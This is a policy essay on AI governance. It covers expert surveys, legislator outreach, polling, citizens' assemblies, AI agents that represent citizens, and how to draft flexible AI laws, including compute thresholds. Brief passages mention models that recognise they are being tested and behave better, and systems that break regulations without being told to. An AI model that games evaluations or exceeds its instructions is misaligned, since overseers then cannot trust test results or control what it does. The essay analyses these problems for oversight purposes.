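The UN panel tried something similar with economic forecasts. Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years, while others expect national income to be 5 to 7 per cent higher by then. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel said the results differ because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether it creates new kinds of work, so legislators know what to ask each economist. But the figures measure different things, and the full-automation scenario describes what would happen if machines did most tasks, not when. A table like the one above would have made these differences easier to see.

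### A survey that looks for disagreement

A legislature that has no published forecasts to compare can survey experts itself. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, usually in the hope that their answers will converge. A Policy Delphi is a variant for questions with no single right answer, and it is meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to study the future of AI governance in Europe.

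The researchers invited 203 experts in the spring of 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. In the first round, participants rated how likely and how desirable various developments were and explained their answers. In the second, they judged more specific policies. The researchers shared only general findings between rounds and let new people join, because they wanted a wide range of views more than a consensus.

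The respondents broadly agreed that whether European AI law stays useful will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. The survey also found a gap between what they wanted and what they expected. For example, they favoured giving citizens a larger role in governing AI but thought it less likely to happen. That gap is more useful to a legislator than either answer alone, because it shows where a policy needs political support more than further argument.

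Asked about dangers to democracy, 55 per cent of the survey's 22 respondents chose the concentration of power and 46 per cent chose disinformation. That is 12 people and 10 people, too few to rank the two dangers. Only one in seven invited experts took part, and only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the results are weak evidence of what developers think. The survey also took place before the AI Act's main duties applied and before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026. Its method would be worth repeating every year or so with a larger group that includes more developers.

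### Reaching legislators

A scientific assessment can't inform legislation if nobody in the legislature reads it. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how to get legislators' attention. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received expert information, some a narrative, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also framed AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for and attended a webinar.

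Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent relative to the control group, and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged (an invented figure), about 13 in every 100 would have engaged in each of the other two groups. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective. The ethical and competitive framings also worked equally well, so someone who wants to discuss safety with state legislators need not present it as a race with China.

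A story can attract attention whether or not it is representative, so an adviser who opens with one should choose a typical case and follow it with the evidence. Engagement also rose more in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures, broadly those with longer sessions, higher pay and more staff. The members with the fewest advisers of their own were therefore harder to reach, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to help part-time legislatures by email.

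The study measured clicks and webinar attendance, not votes, and some of the clicks may have come from staff. Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) came closer to measuring decisions. Zelizer randomly assigned members of one state legislature to receive briefings on pending bills, and the briefings changed whether some of them backed a bill. This is good evidence that legislators can respond to information as well as to party and donors. But most state bills attract little attention, and members may not have had firm views on the ones in the study. Legislators who have already taken a public position on AI would probably be harder to persuade.

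Schiff and Schiff studied AI but did not measure legislators' positions, while Zelizer measured positions on bills on other subjects. A legislature could combine the two approaches by briefing a randomly chosen group of members on an AI bill and comparing their votes with those of the other members. The members would have to agree to this, and those left out could be briefed after the vote.

Another experiment shows why legislators may need an adviser they already trust. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to state legislators on several policy issues. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the machine-written emails almost as often as the students' emails, with response rates less than two percentage points apart.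 If emails from a 2020 model could pass for a constituent's, good writing is no longer much evidence that a knowledgeable person, or any person, wrote the message.

Direct briefings avoid that problem, since legislators can see who is speaking and ask questions. On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol for about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Speakers disagreed about what AGI meant. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a system that could "automate the process of automation". The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes similar disagreement in the wider debate about when AGI will arrive. Some people expect it within the decade, others expect it in ten or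 twenty years, and others dismiss the concept as incoherent.

The participants broadly agreed that this uncertainty strengthened the case for early planning, and looked for "no-regrets" measures that would be useful whichever forecast proved right. The Federation's options included government testing of models, emergency exercises, and a coordination centre based partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Federation also proposed defining advanced AI by what a system can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, so that officials would not have to agree on the meaning of AGI first. A sceptic might well regret the more expensive measures, but none of them depends on a particular forecast of when AGI will arrive.

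The Federation was less neutral than the two international panels. It offered policy options, and it held the event with funding from its partner, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The report discloses the funding and states that participants do not necessarily endorse the options. The forum took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The rule encourages frank discussion, but a legislator who reads only the report cannot tell whether a warning came from a developer, a campaigner or an independent scientist.

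Foster, a physicist, and Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, were also among the easiest members of Congress to interest in the subject. Both are Democrats. The report records what people said at the forum but not whether any legislator changed position afterwards. Organisers of a similar briefing for the new Congress could invite more members from both parties who have never worked on AI, ask them beforehand what they think of a particular bill, and ask again six months later.

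## Finding out what the public wants and giving it a say

Legislators can learn from briefings what AI might do, but they have to ask their constituents which benefits they want and how much risk they would accept in return. The ways of asking range from a one-minute poll to months of meetings.

### Why ask the public

The reason people give most often for involving the public is legitimacy, which Saunders relied on when he told the Senate that people in serious danger should have a say. This argument holds even if the public's advice is no better than the experts'. But it requires that everyone have a fair chance to take part, through a vote or a lottery, so a hearing that only lobbyists and campaigners attend is not enough.

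Some members of the public also know things that officials don't, because they have lost a benefit through a faulty automated decision or a job through automation. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) calls them "citizen experts", a term from earlier work on environmental policy. A government that wants this knowledge should look for the people affected, who may be a small and unusual group. Their experience is limited to today's AI, however, because nobody has yet lived with AGI.

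Politicians have a more practical reason to find out what the public wants, because rules tend to last longer when voters support them. A law that slowed AI development would anger powerful companies, and if few voters had wanted it, a later Congress could repeal it with little risk of losing votes. Legislators therefore need to know how many people support such a law and how strongly they feel about it.

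Few people could say whether 10²⁶ operations is a sensible threshold for a safety law, and critics object that most know too little about AI to help. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, answered a similar objection about nuclear strategy in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that experts know more about what the weapons can do, but that this gives them no special authority over which risks are worth running.

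The same distinction applies to AGI. Suppose researchers agreed that a year's delay would cut the chance of a disastrous accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would also hold back a cancer drug by a year. They could defend both estimates better than anyone else. A cancer patient and a healthy 20-year-old might still disagree about whether the delay was worthwhile, and technical expertise would not help either of them decide.

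Dahl's reply is weaker when people's preferences depend on mistaken beliefs. Someone who thinks AI has already cured cancer, or that accidents are impossible, may choose a policy they would reject if they knew more, which is a good reason to inform people before asking them.

Newcomers can also find gaps in a law. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people who knew little about two AI bills a tool that explains legislation and answers questions about it. When the researchers asked what they would change, the participants mostly wanted to know what the bills covered, how licensing and data retention would work, and who would enforce the rules, which a good regulator would also ask. But the participants rarely opened the passages that the tool cited, so they were largely trusting an AI system's account of the bills.

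### What polls show

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled Americans about the speed of AI development. The AP's article, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), omits the sample size and the full question. But an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), produced a very similar headline figure.

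| Speed of AI development | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pew, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% | 63% |
| About right | 27% | 19% |
| Too slow | 8% | 2% |
| Not sure | No figure reported | 16% |

Pew's results include people who were not sure, and its shares for "about right" and "too slow" are smaller than AP-NORC's. Some people who told AP-NORC the speed was about right may therefore have had no firm opinion. The share who said "too fast" is nearly the same in both polls, which suggests that it does not depend much on whether people can say they are unsure. However, the polls were seven months apart, so opinion may also have changed.

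About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around four in ten trusted neither party on AI.

These answers don't specify a policy, because people who answer "too fast" may want different things. A Minnesota truck driver told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry might want retraining or a tax on automation, while someone who fears a loss of control might want a halt to frontier development.

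Some pollsters have asked about superintelligence directly, often on behalf of groups that want stricter rules. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In it, 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults taken between 29 September and 5 October. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, reported that 64 per cent thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it.

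That 64 per cent combines two positions. Some people would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe, while others want something like Sanders's permanent ban. The poll's margin of error of 2.2 percentage points doesn't account for this difference, because it covers only chance variation in who was sampled and would be the same even if the question were badly misleading.

Pollsters can get more considered answers by briefing people within the survey. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) wrote a questionnaire that cites research on AI's economic effects and describes problems with existing systems, such as showing bias, giving wrong information and breaking regulations without being told to. This approach is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but respondents read the material alone and cannot question it or hear how a decision would affect someone else.

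### The election and the data centres

AI became a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split this into 23 per cent who said crucial and 33 per cent who said major, but they say the question was about data centres alone. The wording matters because a voter angry about electricity prices could say yes to either version, while one who feared AGI but had no opinion on data centres might say yes only to the version that mentioned AI.

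According to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, the research firm SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews across all 50 states before the polls closed and another 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists nearly 80,000 respondents for most of its national questions. Seven news organisations shared the survey, so matching numbers from two of them usually come from the same interviews. Most respondents came from random samples, and SSRS recruited others through internet advertising and similar methods.

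With so many respondents, chance is a minor source of error. A bigger problem is that pollsters asked how important the issue was, and people can call several issues crucial in the same survey. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Rating an issue as important also doesn't show which side a voter is on. Most were probably opponents here, since 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

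Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but these were not a national referendum. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that data-centre regulation was not on most ballots, though it featured in the campaigns of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

None of this is strong evidence of what people think about AGI. Residents may object to a data centre because of its electricity use, its tax breaks or its owner's political connections, even if they hope AGI will cure cancer. Others may welcome the construction jobs despite fearing AGI. If the 76 per cent who oppose a local data centre and the 64 per cent who think AI is developing too fast came from the same population, between 12 and 36 per cent of people would oppose the data centre without thinking AI is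 developing too fast. This is a crude estimate, and the real figures may be different because the first poll covered voters and the second all adults.

The two issues also divide politicians differently. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centres, but the party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

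Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were AI boosters. This would show that boosting AI was unpopular only if boosters were less common among comparable Republicans who won. Many Republicans favoured data centres, and most who lose in a Democratic landslide represent competitive districts anyway.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) links voters' opinions of data centres to their opinions of AI, which is a reason to take the vote more seriously. Data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and some of the opposition to them is surely about AI itself. The results do not show how much, or what those voters would want Congress to do about AGI. They are much better evidence that developers will have trouble finding places to build, which could slow AI development whatever people think of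 AI.

### How to ask people who have studied the issue

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. Assemblies differ in size and length, but a well-run one goes roughly like this:

1. A government or parliament sets the question and promises to respond to the answer.
2. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people. They hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the members match the population by age, sex, region and education. They usually pay members for their time.
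3. Members spend several days reading briefings and questioning speakers. An advisory group of people with opposing views checks the material for balance, and members can ask for other speakers.
4. Members discuss the choices in small groups, where a trained facilitator stops anyone from dominating.
5. They draft recommendations and vote on them. The final report gives the votes and often the minority's reasons.
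6. The authority replies in public, ideally to each recommendation.

The lottery does not remove every bias, because most people who are invited decline. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 6 per cent of the worried accept an invitation compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be worried. Balancing the group by age and sex won't correct this unless worry is closely related to age and sex. Organisers can ask volunteers for their views on AI and balance the group on those too.

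The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. Participants get a balanced briefing, talk in small groups and question experts with competing views. Then they answer the original survey again, in private. The result is the change in their answers rather than a joint recommendation. A control group answers both surveys but skips the discussion, which shows whether people's views changed in the meantime for other reasons, such as the news.

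Opinions can change a lot during deliberation. At America in One Room, a deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A slanted briefing could also produce a change this large, so the change does not prove that people ended up wiser. Anyone relying on the result should read the briefing first.

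A deliberative poll suits a legislator who wants to know whether informed people would accept slower progress in exchange for more safety testing, because a large sample can estimate the percentage who would. With 60 people, the margin of error is about 13 points even if the sample is perfectly random. An assembly is better when nobody has written down the right options yet, since its members can come up with their own.

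### Exercises on AI since 2023

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April, wrote a joint vision for AI in Europe and presented it to officials. The panel met too late to affect the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, because negotiators had reached political agreement on it in December 2023. Its work could still have mattered, because the organisers had aimed it at the EU's priorities for the following five years.

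Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to AI. After deliberating, majorities in all four countries thought AI's impact had been positive. This is compatible with the later American polls, because people can like what AI has done so far and still want it to develop more slowly.

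Meta was free to ignore the results. It had also limited the subject to how chatbots behave, so participants could not decide whether companies should build much more powerful systems. In 2025, Stanford ran another forum for a group of companies including Meta and Microsoft. Participants in the United States and India discussed AI agents.

A third exercise had a small effect that outsiders can trace. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and in 2024 it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the principles for its commercial models. Participants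 had no expert briefing or group discussion, so this was closer to an interactive poll than to an assembly.

None of these exercises covered the conditions, if any, under which developers should build AGI. An assembly could consider this, perhaps starting with a narrower question that the *Pacing the Frontier* signers raised about when companies should be allowed to let AI systems automate AI research. Experts could explain what this automation might involve and where they disagree. Members would then decide what assurances they want before it goes further, and who should give them.

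National governments can afford citizens' assemblies. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 had 108 members and cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. That total is less than 1 per cent of the AI Security Institute's annual budget. France's climate convention, with 150 members and a longer programme, had a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

A bigger problem is that assemblies are slow. The French convention lasted about nine months, and if an AI assembly took as long, the models it discussed could be out of use by the time it finished. An assembly would do better to consider matters that change slowly, such as which decisions people should never hand over to AI. A government could also keep a standing panel, replace some of its members every year and convene it when something urgent came up.

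### Letting AI agents speak for people

Even a standing panel leaves out almost everyone. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could represent far more people. An agent interviews someone about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. All eight researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, which could use such a system to gather public input on its own policies.

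In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each person tried three processes in random order, on different topics. In one, they joined the discussion themselves; in another, an agent spoke for them; and in the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They preferred taking part directly, rating their satisfaction with it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single model.

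The researchers report that the agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The first figure depends on which measure of satisfaction they use. Their effect sizes, in standard deviations, give the following:

| Measure | Agents' lead over single model | Direct participation's lead over single model | Share of gap recovered |
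|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | About 82% |

The agents beat the single model on every measure, but the headline figure comes from the satisfaction measure that favours them most.

The "direct" discussion was also unlike an assembly, because each person talked only with four AI agents playing other members of the public. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion. Some liked how accurately their agent had represented them, while one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

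A separate experiment with simulated people showed how users could influence the outcome. Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the group's final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent for each, the similarity is 80 per cent, because a fifth of the budget would have to move to match that person's split.

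People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. Speaking later also helped, as did using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. A company or campaign that learned these tactics could gain an advantage over everyone who had given their agent a polite, simple request. Among the human participants, 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Rules on message length and speaking order might help, but the researchers have not tested them.

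The agents also agreed too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, they reached agreement at the first opportunity every time, a result that would raise doubts about the organisers of a human assembly. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more for one priority means less for another.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could deliberate on confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This could be useful where secrecy is unavoidable. But people would have no way to check what had persuaded their agent, and a developer could claim public backing for a policy without disclosing the evidence behind it. The researchers recommend caution and want agents to amplify human participation, not replace it. A government could reasonably use them to collect views before an assembly, or to test its draft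 on people who did not attend.

### Whether anyone listens

Schiff, who also worked on the email experiment with state legislators, studied whether Congress follows the public's attention to AI. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress. He tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, after accounting for the trend in each group's tweets. He also sorted the tweets by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition.

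In a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 per cent. Congress had a much smaller effect on the public, about 2 per cent. The public's effect on Congress was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics (not statistically significant) and close to zero for competition. A second model, which looked at effects over the following weeks, produced the same pattern.

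Schiff concludes that the public can draw Congress's attention to AI but has no special influence on its attention to AI ethics. The second conclusion is less certain, because Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics and the study could easily have missed a real effect. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half, while it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent of the public's to 8. Members of Congress seem to have picked up the subject mainly from other sources, perhaps researchers, campaigners or the press.

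People who tweet with #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and a senator's tweet doesn't change the law. An outside event, such as a product launch, could have prompted both groups to tweet at the same time. The study also ended years before AI became an election issue. WPXI quotes a policy director who supports mandatory audits and is more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the public has become more engaged. That is one advocate's impression, but it is consistent with the number of AI bills that followed the election.

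The available figures probably overstate how often governments act on the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. A 2020 OECD review collected 289 deliberative exercises and found data on what happened to the recommendations for 55 of them. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of those 55 exercises, and none in 11 per cent. But governments are more likely to keep records of their successes. If none of the other 234 exercises had led to that much action, the success rate would be about 15 per cent. Many of the exercises also dealt with local planning or services, where the body that asked the question could act on the answer itself, which no single government can do for AGI.

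Officials also choose which recommendations to adopt. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font and colleagues tracked proposals from 39 participatory exercises in Spain and found that authorities were less likely to adopt those that cost more or challenged existing policy. A recommendation to slow AI development would cost more and challenge existing policy.

The effect of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on what politicians do with its recommendations, as Ireland and France show. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, the government called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021, the convention's members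 gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

Schiff mentions the term "participation-washing" for consultation that serves the sponsor's image. A government or company may consult only people who already agree with it, misreport what they think, or hold a consultation to put off stronger action. Several warning signs are visible from outside:

- The sponsor has already made the main decision, or asks only about its details.
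- It chooses the speakers and writes the briefing without opponents to check them.
- It sets no date by which it will reply, or replies to the report as a whole and not to each recommendation.
- It publishes a summary but withholds the votes, the minority's reasons or the full survey results.
- A year later, nobody can name a decision that the exercise changed.

An honest sponsor may consider the public's recommendation and reject it for good reasons. Requiring sponsors to give their reasons makes it easier to distinguish this from ignoring the recommendation. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament has to debate each assembly's recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them, and the council checks what the parliament does afterwards.

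## Writing rules that can be changed as AI changes

A parliament that accepts a recommendation from citizens or scientists still has to turn it into law. Parts of an AI law will probably be wrong within a year or two, because nobody knows what models will be able to do by then. The drafters have to decide which rules to set in the law itself, who may change the others, and what happens if nobody acts.

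### Statute or regulator

A detailed statute gives companies certainty. Voters can see who made each rule, and officials cannot quietly weaken it when a company complains. But only the legislature can correct a mistake, and it may lack the time or votes to do so.

Legislators can state the aim in the law and let a regulator write the details. The regulator can hire specialists and revise the details without waiting for a vote, though it may also leave them unchanged for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit for lead in the air in 1978. The law required it to review such limits every five years, but it did not tighten this one until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 per cent after a court had ordered a review.

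American courts have also made it risky for Congress to give agencies vague mandates. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If Congress merely told an agency to keep AI safe, the agency's first serious rule would invite a lawsuit.

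The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which came out of Obernolte and Trahan's long draft bill, delegates more explicitly. It would give a new under secretary at the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The under secretary would then have to review them at least once a year. Congress would decide which harms count as catastrophic and how large the fines are, and the under secretary would decide what a good framework contains. This division is sensible because opinions about which harms are intolerable change more slowly than methods of testing a model.

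### Rules that wait for a condition

An if-then rule requires a stated action once a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must secure the weights against foreign spies before using the model any further. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on a date for AGI. Those who doubt that AI will ever have this ability can accept the rule because they expect it to require little of them, and those who think the ability will come soon get a commitment in advance.

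They do have to agree on a test. Someone also has to run it often, because at METR's four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 2.8-fold in six months. The condition therefore has to be set well below the dangerous level. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

Companies wrote the first if-then rules for frontier AI themselves, so they can also change them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it changed its policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A legal duty would be harder to drop. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, until federal safeguards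 are in place.

### Expiry dates

Legislators who are unsure about a rule can give it an expiry date. That forces a later legislature to look at the evidence, and it can win votes from those who would oppose a permanent measure. In June 2026, Trahan and Obernolte used an expiry date to soften the most disputed part of their draft, a clause displacing state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said of a three-year clause that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

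An expiry date also changes who benefits from deadlock. Opponents of a permanent safety law need a majority to repeal it. If the law has an expiry date, they only have to block a vote to renew it. The US ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reassess a law. Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

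For most AI safety rules, a compulsory review is better than automatic expiry, because the rule stays in force even if the legislature is too busy to act. Expiry suits powers that a government might abuse, such as the power to shut down a company's work at short notice.

### Emergency powers and defaults

An ordinary American regulation takes months, because the agency must publish a draft and consider comments. An emergency power lets officials act within hours on incomplete evidence. Winter and Bullock left such powers out of their plan because they feared a government would use them against its opponents, but the FRONTIER Act includes them and tries to limit them.

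Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the limits on this power. A provisional order lapses after 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding to renew it. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in court.

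These limits deal well with a Secretary who is too eager but do nothing about one who is too slow, because models remain legal until the Secretary objects. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead make developers submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and that a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. If the agency had too few testers, models would therefore be released unexamined. If the bill banned release until the agency had finished, the same shortage would hold up launches. A legislature that expects its regulator to be understaffed should consider carefully whether to allow a model's release before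 its review is finished.

### What a count of operations misses

A law on frontier models has to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. Most drafters have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a weight in the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training data, so a common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

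Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. That works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, although R1 was one of the best models in the world when it came out.

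Compute still has advantages. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, large runs need data centres that are hard to hide, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what safeguards a model needs.

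A fixed compute threshold soon covers too many models. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, perhaps one or two models had passed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had counted more than 30. Epoch has estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. New York's threshold is ten times higher, so it probably delays the same problem by only about 18 months.

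Raising the compute threshold creates a different problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in January 2027 would take 10²⁵ by about April 2029. A single threshold therefore can't both cover only the most advanced models, which requires raising it over time, and cover every model above a fixed level of danger, which requires lowering it.

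Training compute also doesn't measure what companies do with a model after training it. They can use a large model's answers to train a small one that performs nearly as well on many tasks, let a model think for longer, or give it tools and run hundreds of copies together. A specialised model trained on genetic sequences might also help design a pathogen even if training it took far fewer operations than training a chatbot, which is why President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for such models.

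Some researchers would rather base the rules on the developer, because a company that spends billions on AI research is likely to build dangerous systems by whatever method works best. Rules for the whole company also cover models it never releases. The FRONTIER Act places its heavier duties on developers with at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years, and the heaviest on those with at least $10 billion. But both tiers also require minimum revenues and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the spending test only narrows the law's reach. Neither a spending test alone nor the Act's combined test would cover a cheap model from a small laboratory.

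Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but they are expensive, open to dispute and possible only once a model exists, so they are unsuitable for deciding who has to test. A workable rule could use a compute or spending threshold to decide which developers must test their models, then use the results to set their duties. It would also let the regulator add a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. The EU's rules are close to this, since the Commission can designate such models, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

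The laws and bills differ most in who may change the number:

| Law or bill | Threshold in operations | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | The Secretary of Energy, with Congress's approval |
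| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | The secretary of a new AI department, every year |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set up a federal programme to assess AI systems. The bill's approval rule, as described by CongressDocket, an unofficial tracker of legislation, would protect the threshold from officials who wanted to weaken it but would slow any correction. The FRONTIER Act's rule has a clearer flaw, because the official must take account of improvements in efficiency, which will often call for a lower threshold, but has no power to lower it.

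### California after the veto

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which AI safety campaign groups had helped develop. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies objected, and Wiener accepted some of their objections. In August he dropped a planned new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

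Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whatever they were used for. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, though a law that covers only some dangerous models can still be better than none.

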